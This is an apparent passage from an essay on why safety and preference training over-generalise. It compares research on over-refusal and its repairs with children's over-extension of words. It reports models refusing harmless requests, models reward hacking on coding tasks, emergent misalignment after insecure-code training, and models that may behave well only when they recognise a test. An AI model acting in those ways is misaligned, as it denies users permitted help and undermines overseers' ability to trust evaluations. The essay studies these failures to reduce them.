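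To test this account, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from training requests and keep everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely. Before safety training, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 4% of these harmless versions. The researchers then fine-tuned it with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(x,\text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(x,\text{answer})$$

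where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the harmful requests.

With $\alpha = 1$, the model was trained only on refusals and refused every harmless version. It also refused 96% of versions that GPT-4o had rewritten to have little in common with the originals, so it had learned something close to "refuse everything". With $\alpha = 0.2$ and general harmless requests in the second sum, it refused 71% of the harmless versions and 45% of the GPT-4o rewrites. The model refused more often when a request shared more with the harmful training data, which supports the idea of triggers.

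General harmless requests do little to correct over-generalisation because few of them contain the triggers. For most of them, the coarse rule and the intended rule predict the same label, as they do for the agreeing pairs in the 1,000-pair example.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe how refusal spreads from one request to another. When training teaches a model to refuse a request $x$, the probability that it refuses another request $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity $K$:

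$$\Delta P(\text{refuse}\mid x') \propto K(x',x)$$

$K$ is large when the same parameters affect the responses to both requests in the same way. A training step that increases refusal of one request will then also increase refusal of the other.

Lu and colleagues tracked a small Qwen model through supervised safety training on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The similarity between harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes stayed high throughout, and refusals of both kinds of request rose together. The probability of refusing even an ordinary question about hurricanes reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training.

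This fits the view that a model learns the coarse rule first. But the results are not evidence that ordinary safety training refines it later, because the similarity that causes refusal to spread did not fall.

### Refusal statements and keywords

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that the form of the training responses also matters. A typical response to a harmful request begins with a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", then gives a rationale explaining the danger. They suspected that the fixed statement taught models to associate refusal with individual words in the request.

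They tested this by supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests built around five keywords: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. They made five versions of the data. In each version, only the roughly 51 responses to requests with one chosen keyword began with a refusal statement, and the other responses contained only a rationale. They then gave each model 250 harmless requests, 50 for each keyword. The table shows how often the models complied:

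| Keyword in the harmless request | No refusal statements in training | Statements attached to another keyword (average) | Statements attached to this keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 83.0% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 42.0% | 36% |
| Steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

For every keyword, compliance was lowest when the refusal statements had accompanied that keyword in training. The average gap between the last two columns is 11 percentage points. Because the harmful requests were the same in every version, the placement of the statements is the likely cause. Some of the gaps are small, though, and those for "kill" and "money" amount to about three requests each. Compliance with the money requests also fell by 18 points even when the statements accompanied a different word, a broader effect that keywords cannot explain.

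Refusal statements may increase over-refusal partly because they are a fixed opening. When Kim and Kim began every safety response with "Thank you for asking!" instead, the model complied with 44% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 39% with refusal statements and 71% with rationales alone. Using 15 different wordings for the refusal raised compliance to 55%. A fixed opening may let the model choose between an ordinary answer and a safety response at the first word, before it has written anything about the request.

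### Three repairs compared

Each of these explanations suggests a way to correct over-generalisation. Xue and colleagues used the refusal triggers themselves as harmless training examples. After supervised fine-tuning with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, the uncensored Llama 3 refused 99% of harmless database questions and 96% of school mathematics problems. When 248 trigger-matched examples were used instead, it refused 5% and 1%.

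Xue and colleagues attribute this improvement to words such as "drop" and "execute", which are ordinary terms in database work. That does not explain the improvement on the mathematics problems, so the matched examples probably also countered a more general tendency to refuse.

The examples had to stay close to the harmful requests. Replacing them with the most distant rewrites raised refusals on a set of everyday requests from 21% to 60% and lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 8% to 4%.

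Lu and colleagues added a contrastive learning stage before ordinary safety training. It trained the model to represent harmful requests and harmless look-alikes differently, while keeping the representations within each group similar. The researchers applied it at a middle layer and froze the later layers. This lowered the similarity $K$ between the two groups, so refusal should have spread less to the harmless requests during safety training.

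The harmless look-alikes in this contrastive stage came from XSTest. They helped less when Lu and colleagues just added them to the safety training data. On OR-Bench, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 34% of harmless prompts after ordinary safety training, 53% with the added data and 71% with the contrastive stage. Models trained this way lost some general knowledge. For example, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one science test fell from 45% to 39%.

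Kim and Kim removed the refusal statements from the training responses and kept the rationales. The resulting model still declined to explain how to blow up a house, but it gave instructions for blowing up a balloon. Models trained on rationales that named the requested action complied with 80% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 66% for generic rationales. A specific rationale links the refusal to what makes the request dangerous, which gives the model more information about which requests to refuse.

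The following table compares each repair with a model that had similar safety training without it:

| Repair and model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Separation $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger-matched data, Llama 3 | 99.85% → 59.21% | 98.64% → 92.05% | −2.2 → 2.1 |
| Trigger-matched data, Qwen2.5 | 99.55% → 51.55% | 99.55% → 95.15% | 0.0 → 2.9 |
| Contrastive refinement, Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% | 95% → 94% | 2.3 → 3.6 |
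| Contrastive refinement, Llama-3-8B | 41% → 15% | 93% → 91% | 3.0 → 4.0 |
| Rationales only, Llama-3.1-8B | 61% → 29% | 98% → 96% | 3.4 → 4.1 |
| Rationales only, Mistral-7B | 51% → 25% | 99.5% → 95% | 5.3 → 4.0 |

The three groups of researchers used different test prompts, so values of $D$ are comparable only within a row. For contrastive refinement, the column for harmful requests counts every response that a judge model classified as safe, whether or not it was a refusal.

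Contrastive refinement provides the best evidence that training can refine the boundary between harmless and harmful prompts. In the smallest Qwen model, compliance with harmless OR-Bench prompts rose from 72% to 83%, and the share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 72% to 81%. Moving the refusal threshold alone can't improve both, because a model that refuses fewer harmless prompts would also refuse fewer harmful ones.

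Trigger-matched data seem to have both refined the boundary and moved the threshold, because the models also refused fewer harmful requests. The results of a smaller test, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, are less clear. After reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward, the model trained with trigger-matched data refused 18% of the harmless requests and 95% of the harmful ones, while the model trained with general data refused 67% and 100%. $D$ has no finite value when a model refuses every harmful request, and with so few requests, a moved threshold could explain much of the difference between the models.

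The effect of rationales depends on the model and the test. On direct harmful requests, $D$ rose for Llama and fell for Mistral, so rationales seem to have only moved Mistral's refusal threshold. But on prompts designed to get around safety training, Mistral's average rate of harmful compliance was 15% with rationales alone and 16% with refusal statements. By that measure its boundary improved, since it also refused far fewer harmless requests.

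### Safe completions

Earlier safety training taught policies to decide from the request whether to answer or refuse. For GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI instead used safe completions, which train the policy on the safety of its response. During reinforcement learning, unsafe responses lose reward, and safe responses earn more reward the more helpful they are. A response can also earn reward by giving general information or suggesting a safer alternative.

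Someone who asks which household chemicals produce a poisonous gas when mixed may want to clean a bathroom safely or to hurt someone. A policy trained to refuse has to infer which is more likely, whereas one trained on safe completions can name the products to keep apart and leave out details that would help someone produce the gas deliberately.

OpenAI reported that this training made responses safer and more helpful than training on refusals, especially for requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Researchers cannot tell from refusal rates whether the boundary was refined or the threshold moved. A policy that answered every request but withheld dangerous details would refuse nothing, so on a refusal benchmark it would look like a policy with no safety training. Researchers would need to measure how much dangerous information the responses to harmful requests contain and how useful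 the responses to harmless requests are.

A coarse rule could also return as vague advice instead of refusals. For example, a policy might answer vaguely whenever a request mentions chemicals, even when a chemistry student needs an exact answer, and counting refusals would not detect this.

### Keeping a trained behaviour from spreading

Over-refusal starts with a behaviour that developers want, but developers also need to keep unwanted behaviours from spreading, such as the insecure code that led to emergent misalignment. They can stop training early or filter the data, as OpenAI did with the goblins, both described above. Three other methods keep the bad examples but change what the model can learn from them.

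Inoculation prompting adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. The model can then fit the bad examples by following the request, so training puts less pressure on it to become worse in general. Developers leave the request out when they deploy the model.

The invented model of insecure code, in which the log-odds of a bad response start at −5, shows how this could work. Suppose an instruction to write insecure code raises the starting log-odds to 1 whenever it is present. Training then has much less left to do, and it divides the remaining increase equally between the general adjustment, the coding adjustment and a stronger response to the instruction. If training continues until 95% of the responses to the training prompts are bad, the model behaves as follows when the instruction is absent:

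| Training method | Bad responses on coding prompts | Bad responses on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 27% |
| Instruction that already produces the behaviour | 2% | 1% |
| Instruction that has no effect at first | 57% | 9% |

The instruction therefore works best if the model already follows it before training.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar effect in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments. When the prompt told the model that cheating on the coding tasks was acceptable, the model still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere. The same effect may explain why the educational version of insecure code did not cause emergent misalignment.

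Inoculation prompting has several weaknesses. Developers have to know which bad behaviour the data contain before they can ask for it. The model still learns the behaviour, so a later prompt that resembles the instruction can trigger it. Training a model to follow harmful instructions may also make it more likely to follow other harmful instructions.

In concept ablation fine-tuning, researchers first look for directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to an unwanted concept, for instance with a sparse autoencoder. They remove those directions throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the data without them, and stop removing them when training ends. In reported experiments on insecure code, this greatly reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions while the model still learned the coding task. SteerRM instead removes features from a reward model that has already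 finished training.

In the invented model, blocking the general adjustment would keep the rate of bad responses to other prompts at 0.7%. But the method can fail if researchers miss part of the concept. Suppose two internal features both raise bad behaviour on every prompt. Ordinary training would produce bad responses to 57% of other prompts. Removing only one of the features would still leave 27%, because training would strengthen the other one more. Removing a feature can also damage a useful ability that depends on it.

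A third method is to keep the model's behaviour the same outside the training task. Developers can add a KL penalty for changing its responses to unrelated prompts, or mix in examples of good responses to such prompts, which reversed the spread of bad behaviour in the invented model. Xue and colleagues' trigger-matched data follow the same principle, since they include harmless requests that the model should still answer.

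A strong penalty can prevent a model from learning a task that requires large changes to the model. Added data may protect the model's behaviour only in the situations they cover. For example, the model was still misaligned on agentic tasks after Anthropic's safety training on chat prompts.

### Broader training sets

Developers could extend the same principle to alignment training as a whole. They train policies mostly on conversations and limited tasks and hope the resulting behaviour carries over to decisions with much higher stakes. Some alignment researchers propose training on those decisions directly, including whether to evade human control and how to reason about one's own goals. Developers would also vary the setting, length and wording of each case, so that the model learns which details don't matter. These cases might need to be only a small part of the training data.

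The main objection is that developers can no longer use a case to test whether a model generalises once they have trained the model on it. Lu and colleagues had this problem on a small scale. Their contrastive stage used all 250 of XSTest's harmless prompts, so high scores on XSTest were weak evidence of how the model would handle new requests, and they had to rely on four other benchmarks. Convincing situations in which a model could escape human control are harder to write than harmless prompts, and a developer who trains on most of them will have few left for testing.

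Developers could hold back whole kinds of situation from training instead of random examples, for instance by training on seven of ten kinds and testing on the other three. Success on those three would show that the behaviour extends beyond the kinds of situation in the training data. But if the model failed and the developers changed the training in response, the three test kinds would have influenced the training and would be less useful as a test.

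Unusual, high-stakes cases may also look artificial, so a model could learn to recognise them as tests and behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Critics of the proposal say that similar training seems to have had this effect on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Supporters reply that more varied cases might make tests harder to recognise, but they are unsure how much this would help. A model trained for honesty might also already represent a narrower idea, such as honesty when someone can check, which fits every checked training case just as well.

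## What children's concept learning does and does not show

Children also apply rules too broadly and later stop. A toddler may call a cat "dog", and a three-year-old who used to say "went" may start saying "goed". If reward models and policies learn in the same way, a coarse rule is a normal stage that further experience corrects.

### The case for the analogy

Psychologists call it over-extension when a child applies a word to things outside its adult meaning. Eve Clark proposed in an influential 1973 account that a child first links a word to a few features, such as having four legs, and later adds others until the word covers the same things it does for adults. On this account, the child's early meaning of "dog" is a coarse rule that is later refined.

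In *Overextension in Early Language Development*, Rescorla (1980) followed six children from about 12 months to between 18 and 20 months, while their mothers kept diaries of what they said. The children over-extended a third of their first 75 or so words at least once. The share fell from 45% for the first 25 words to 20% for the last 25. One boy used "clock" for watches, meters, dials, bracelets and an emblem on a dishwasher before limiting it to clocks and watches. Four children used "hot" for forbidden or frightening things such as fragile glassware, apparently because they had learned the word in situations that also involved a warning. Xue and colleagues' refusal triggers form in a similar way, when a model links refusal to harmless parts of a harmful request.

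Over-regularisation is the same kind of error in grammar, where the child applies a regular pattern to an exception, as in "goed" or "foots". Children do not hear these forms from their parents, so they must be applying a general rule, though almost all of them eventually stop making these errors.

In 2004, Timothy Rogers and James McClelland showed that a neural network learning about plants and animals can reproduce the move from broad to narrow concepts. Saxe and colleagues later explained this order mathematically. They also point to two findings about children that fit their theory. Children's guesses about which things share a new property often become more specific with age, and children can firmly believe things that are false during long periods when their knowledge seems to change little.

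The analogy with children's concept learning has some support, because a simple neural network trained by gradual error correction also learns broad distinctions before fine ones. But the psychological evidence is more mixed than the examples suggest.

### Narrow, then broad, then corrected

In 1976, Eleanor Rosch and colleagues described basic-level categories, which are intermediate in breadth. Children usually learn the name of one, such as "dog", before the broader "animal" or the narrower "Dalmatian". Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough, however, found evidence that infants distinguish broad groups, such as animals and vehicles, before they distinguish kinds of animal. Both findings can be right, since one concerns names and the other how infants respond to objects before they can talk. But together they give no general reason to expect a model to learn its broadest rule first. A reward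 model might learn "longer explanations are better" before it learns either "longer is better" or "longer explanations of medical questions are better".

Children also do not always start with a broad meaning and then narrow it. In the first two of the seven months that Rescorla analysed, children over-extended (used too broadly) only about 10% of the words they used. The figure then rose to between 24% and 29%. Of the over-extended words that children had learned earliest, 63% were used correctly or too narrowly for at least a month before they were over-extended.

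Over-regularisation follows a similar course. *Overregularization in language acquisition* (Marcus, Pinker and colleagues, 1992) analysed 11,521 past-tense forms of irregular verbs in recordings of 83 children. The children used correct forms for a long period before their first error, and errors began when they started to mark the past tense of regular verbs reliably. They had apparently memorised "went" before they had a rule that could produce "goed".

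This sequence combines broadening with later refinement. Its first half resembles the runs in which Schreiber and Goldstein's models mastered insecure code before their behaviour became worse elsewhere. Good performance on exceptions at an early checkpoint would therefore not show that a model had moved beyond a coarse rule, since the model might not have learned the rule yet.

The errors are also rare, making up only 2.5% of irregular past-tense forms in the median child. A child who says "went" nearly every time has already learned the exception. By contrast, the Gemma reward model tested on RM-Bench chose the wrong answer in more than half of the pairs where style and correctness conflicted.

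Averages can make children look more accurate than they are, however. *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English* (Maslen, Theakston and colleagues, 2004) describes Michael Maratsos's reanalysis of recordings of a boy called Adam. His overall error rate was 3.6%, but it was 54% for verbs that appeared fewer than ten times. These were 22 of his 53 irregular verbs, but he used them so seldom that they hardly affected the average. A reward model's overall accuracy can hide errors on conflict pairs in the same way if those pairs are rare.

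Maslen and colleagues recorded another boy, Brian, for 330 hours when he was between two and four. He made errors in 7.8% of irregular past-tense forms overall but in 43.5% during his worst period. Marcus and colleagues' low median is therefore compatible with a substantial period of over-regularisation in some children.

### Understanding more than speech shows

A child who says "dog" for a cat may still know the difference. One child in Rescorla's study could pick out a strawberry when asked for one, then call it "apple" minutes later. Another responded correctly to the names of at least five vehicles but called all of them "car".

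Some of the odd uses were not mistakes about categories. About a quarter described a connection between things, such as saying "doll" while looking at the crib where the doll usually lay. Almost a fifth seemed to point out a likeness, such as calling a centipede "comb". Only 55% applied a word to something else in the same broader category, such as "truck" for a bus.

Naigles and Gelman (1995), in *Overextensions in comprehension and production revisited*, tested children's understanding of words without asking them to speak. They named an animal and watched which puppet the children looked at. The 99 children, in two groups with average ages of about 21 and 27 months, looked more at the correct puppet when it was present. This shows that they could match the word to the better of two options, but not that they knew the limits of its meaning. Children do sometimes over-extend words in comprehension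 as well. In Rescorla's study, one child chose a toy train when asked for a car. Gershkoff-Stowe and colleagues (2006) note that such errors support the idea that some early word meanings are incomplete.

Ferreira Pinto and Xu (2020), in *A computational theory of child overextension*, propose that one set of concepts can produce both patterns. In their model, the probability that a child uses word $w$ for object $c$ is

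$$P(w\mid c) = \frac{p(c\mid w)\,p(w)}{\sum_{w'} p(c\mid w')\,p(w')}$$

Here $p(c\mid w)$ depends on how similar the object is to the word's usual meaning, and $p(w)$ on how often the child hears the word. When the child hears a word and looks for the object, the model uses similarity but gives all the objects in view equal prior probability.

Suppose a balloon has a similarity of 1 to the usual meaning of "balloon" and 0.3 to that of "ball", and a child hears "ball" ten times as often as "balloon". The odds that the child calls the balloon a "ball" are then 0.3 × 10 to 1, a probability of 75%. If the child hears "balloon" with a ball and a balloon in view, the odds of choosing the balloon are 1 to 0.3, a probability of 77%. The child can therefore usually call a balloon a "ball" and still usually understand the word "balloon", using the same concepts in both cases.

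A policy's behaviour and internal representations can differ in a similar way. Llama 2 mentioned that Call of Duty was a video game but still refused to explain how to kill someone in it. A strong general tendency to refuse could have the same effect as the high frequency of "ball". Suppose the log-odds of refusal are 6 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless look-alikes, so the policy refuses 99.8% of the first and 73% of the second. Lowering both log-odds by 3 changes these rates to 95% and 12%. Lowering both equally is enough here because the policy already separates the two kinds of request well.

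In other cases the representations may also be coarse, as in the small Qwen model that Lu and colleagues tracked. A fix that targeted only the tendency to refuse would have helped that model less.

Even when behaviour is clearly too broad, it can be hard to identify the feature behind it. Samuelson (2005) observes that Clark classified a child's use of "dog" for a cat as an over-extension based on shape, although cats and dogs share many other properties. Similarly, when a reward model favours long answers that also contain more detail, it is unclear which feature it is responding to. Researchers can test this with counterfactual pairs that change only one of the two features, which is not possible with diaries of children's speech.

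### How children stop over-generalising

Correction by parents explains little of children's recovery from errors such as "holded". In *Overregularization*, Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990) quote a child who said that her teacher "holded" some baby rabbits. The adult replied twice with "held", but the child kept saying "holded". The report also cites an analysis that found no consistent pattern in how three children's parents responded to errors.

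Researchers have proposed two ways that children could learn from what they hear which uses of a word to avoid. In entrenchment, frequent use of a word in familiar ways makes a new use seem less acceptable, so hearing "the rabbit disappeared" many times may discourage a child from saying "the magician disappeared the rabbit". In pre-emption, a competing expression with the same meaning displaces the new one, so hearing "the magician made the rabbit disappear" may discourage the same error. The two are hard to separate for irregular verbs, because every "went" is both a familiar use and a competitor to "goed".

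Marcus and colleagues argue for a strict form of pre-emption called blocking. A child stores "went" in memory and also has a rule that adds "-ed". Retrieving "went" blocks the rule, but a young child sometimes fails to retrieve it, and the rule then produces "goed". This explains why correct and incorrect forms can appear side by side, and why children make fewer errors on irregular forms that their parents use often.

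Children who say "goed" seem to need more than further evidence that "went" is correct. If "goed" were acceptable and speakers used it a fifth of the time, the chance of hearing "went" 20 times in a row would be only 1%. Yet in the recordings that Marcus and colleagues studied, a boy called Abe said "goed" 53 times and "wented" four times, although he also said "went" 113 times. A failure to retrieve "went" could explain this better than ignorance of the correct form.

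Maslen and colleagues doubt that blocking can account for errors that last so long, because Brian continued to over-regularise some words despite hundreds of correct examples in his own speech and his mother's. They favour a gradual competition, in which the large number of different regular verbs strengthens the "-ed" pattern, while repetition strengthens each irregular form. On both accounts, frequent irregular forms are less likely to be over-regularised, and Brian made fewer errors on words that his mother used more often.

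Each pair in preference training includes a rejected response, which is a kind of evidence that children mostly lack. This evidence can work like pre-emption if the rejected response is the over-general one, such as refusing to answer a harmless question about killing a computer process. Many good answers to unrelated questions would act more like entrenchment. Xue and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, but the same difference may explain why their trigger-matched data worked better than general instructions. The matched data supplied an answer where the model would otherwise have refused.

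The comparison is limited in an important way. No simple rule separates all irregular verbs from regular ones, so children recover largely by memorising exceptions. Learning "went" does not teach a child to say "held", but developers want a model to handle conflict cases it has never seen. Marcus and colleagues found that children make fewer errors on irregular verbs that sound like other irregular verbs, so their memories do generalise a little. But a reward model that recovered mainly by memorising exceptions would remain unreliable on new ones.

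### The size principle

A child can also narrow a word's meaning without hearing a competing word. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, explain this as an inference from a "suspicious coincidence". If "fep" meant any dog, it would be surprising for the first four examples to all be Dalmatians, so the child can infer that it means Dalmatian.

Suppose that a hypothesis $h$ about the word's meaning covers $|h|$ objects, and that each example is a random draw from the objects the word really covers. The probability of any particular object is $1/|h|$. For $n$ independent examples $X$, all within $h$, the probability is

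$$p(X\mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior probability $p(h)$, which represents how plausible the meaning was beforehand. The odds between a narrow and a broad hypothesis are therefore

$$\frac{p(h_{\text{narrow}}\mid X)}{p(h_{\text{broad}}\mid X)} = \frac{p(h_{\text{narrow}})}{p(h_{\text{broad}})}\left(\frac{|h_{\text{broad}}|}{|h_{\text{narrow}}|}\right)^n$$

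If the narrow category has 10 members and the broad one has 100, three examples from the narrow category favour it by $(100/10)^3$, or 1,000 to 1, before accounting for priors. The examples are all consistent with the broad category, but they are less probable under it.

Priors still matter, especially after one example. Suppose the learner initially thinks the broad category 20 times as likely, perhaps because most new names refer to basic-level categories:

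| Examples from the narrow category | Evidence for the narrow category, before priors | Probability of the narrow category | Probability that the word covers the rest of the broad category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 100 to 1 | 83% | 17% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 | 98% | 2% |

Xu and Tenenbaum found this kind of change in 22 adults, who learned invented words from photographs and then chose other objects with the same name. The examples included animals, vegetables and vehicles. The table uses the animal examples to describe the average results:

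| Examples shown | Other Dalmatians chosen | Other breeds of dog chosen | Other animals chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Three Dalmatians | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| A Dalmatian and two other dogs | – | 91% | 4% |
| A Dalmatian and two other kinds of animal | 94% | 91% | 87% |

People generalised less after three similar examples and more after three varied ones. Xu and Tenenbaum report that children also became more willing to apply a word to all dogs after seeing several different dogs.

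A learner needs a good prior to generalise. If it considered every possible set of objects equally likely, the size principle would always favour the set containing only the examples.

### Why preference pairs do not support this inference

The calculation assumes that the examples are a random sample from the category. If an experimenter picks three Dalmatians for an unrelated reason, then asks whether each is a fep and hears "yes" every time, the answers fit "dog" as well as "Dalmatian", and the factor of 1,000 in favour of "Dalmatian" disappears.

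Preference pairs resemble this second case, because developers choose a prompt and two responses, and the judge says which response is better. Suppose one rule is "prefer the longer answer" and another is "prefer the longer answer to requests for an explanation, and ignore length elsewhere". If each rule gives the longer explanation a 90% chance of winning, the probability that it wins in all of three such pairs is $0.9^3 = 0.729$ under both. These pairs therefore don't favour either rule, however many are collected.

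Pairs outside the narrow rule's range can distinguish the two rules. If a prompt asks for a single word and the judge prefers the shorter answer, the narrow rule gives that choice a 50% chance and the broad rule gives it 10%. Three such choices favour the narrow rule by 125 to 1. The reward model therefore needs examples where the broad rule fails, whereas the adults in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment needed only more examples of Dalmatians.

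Supervised fine-tuning has the same gap between prompts. Betley and colleagues' examples of insecure code all came from coding requests. A person who took them as a random sample of the situations where bad behaviour is appropriate would conclude that it is appropriate only in code. But the usual training loss depends on the probability of a response given its prompt, not on why the developers chose that prompt. The loss is no lower if the model notices that every prompt was a coding request, which helps explain why the model also misbehaved outside coding after so many coding examples.

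Among responses to one prompt, however, supervised fine-tuning follows the size principle. A policy's probabilities must add up to one, so a policy that spreads them evenly over 100 responses gives each 1%, while one that spreads them evenly over only ten gives each 10%. Three example answers from those ten are therefore 1,000 times as likely under the more selective policy. The losses for reward models and DPO don't favour selectivity in this way, because they compare only the two responses in each pair.

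Developers could make the selection of prompts informative by telling a model that they sampled the examples from all the situations where a rule applies. But the model would have to rely on existing abilities to use that information, because the standard loss does not reward using it.

### Existing concepts and a search for errors

Saxe and colleagues' network starts with almost no knowledge, but a language model may already have learned the finer distinctions in pretraining. Preference training may therefore select among existing concepts instead of teaching new ones.

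Children also know something about objects before they can name them, so this difference is one of degree. But it affects what we can infer from the order of learning. If training selects existing concepts, the first rule to affect behaviour may be the easiest to strengthen, whether broad or narrow. Changes could also be quick and reversible, as when brief training on secure code undid GPT-4o's emergent misalignment. That reversal would be surprising if the model had to relearn the relevant distinctions from scratch.

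The other difference is that over-optimisation leads a policy towards responses that its reward model scores too highly, whereas when a child calls a strawberry "apple", nobody searches for more objects that will produce the same mistake.

A low error rate is less reassuring in a reward model than in a child, because selecting high-scoring responses can make rare errors common. Suppose a reward model is wrong about 2.5% of responses, the same as children's median rate of over-regularisation, and scores each of them above every good response. A randomly chosen response has a 2.5% chance of being one of these errors. If developers sample 16 responses and keep the one with the highest score, the chance rises to 33%. With 64 responses, it rises to 80%.

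### Experiments the analogy suggests

The gap between children's comprehension and production suggests testing both in a policy at each training checkpoint. Researchers could ask the policy to classify a request as harmful or harmless, then see whether it refuses the same request in a separate conversation. If it correctly classifies harmless requests that resemble harmful ones but still refuses them, it can already make the distinction, and training should connect that distinction to its behaviour. If it fails both tests, it may need examples that teach the distinction itself. Its classifications could be unreliable, so researchers would need to check them against its internal activity.

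Researchers could use nested categories like Xu and Tenenbaum's to test how broadly models apply a learned rule. They could train copies of one model on equal numbers of preference pairs, using questions about a single medicine for one copy, medical questions in general for another, and questions on many subjects for a third. Each copy would learn to prefer a harmless feature, such as ending with an example, and then be tested on new questions at all three levels. Repeating the experiment with 10, 100 and 1,000 pairs would show whether more examples from the narrow group make the rule narrower, as they did for people. The usual loss gives no reason to expect this, so a positive result would suggest that the effect came from pretraining.

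The work on irregular verbs suggests testing the effects of variety and repetition separately. One reward model could train on 200 conflict pairs from 200 kinds of prompt, and another on 200 from only ten kinds, with the same agreeing pairs in both datasets. If the second model improved only on its ten kinds, it would have learned exceptions, as children learn "went" and "held". If the first also improved on kinds of prompt absent from its training, it would have learned more of the intended rule. Researchers should record both models' accuracy on conflict pairs before training and at frequent checkpoints, because the models, like children, could answer correctly at first and only later adopt the coarse rule.
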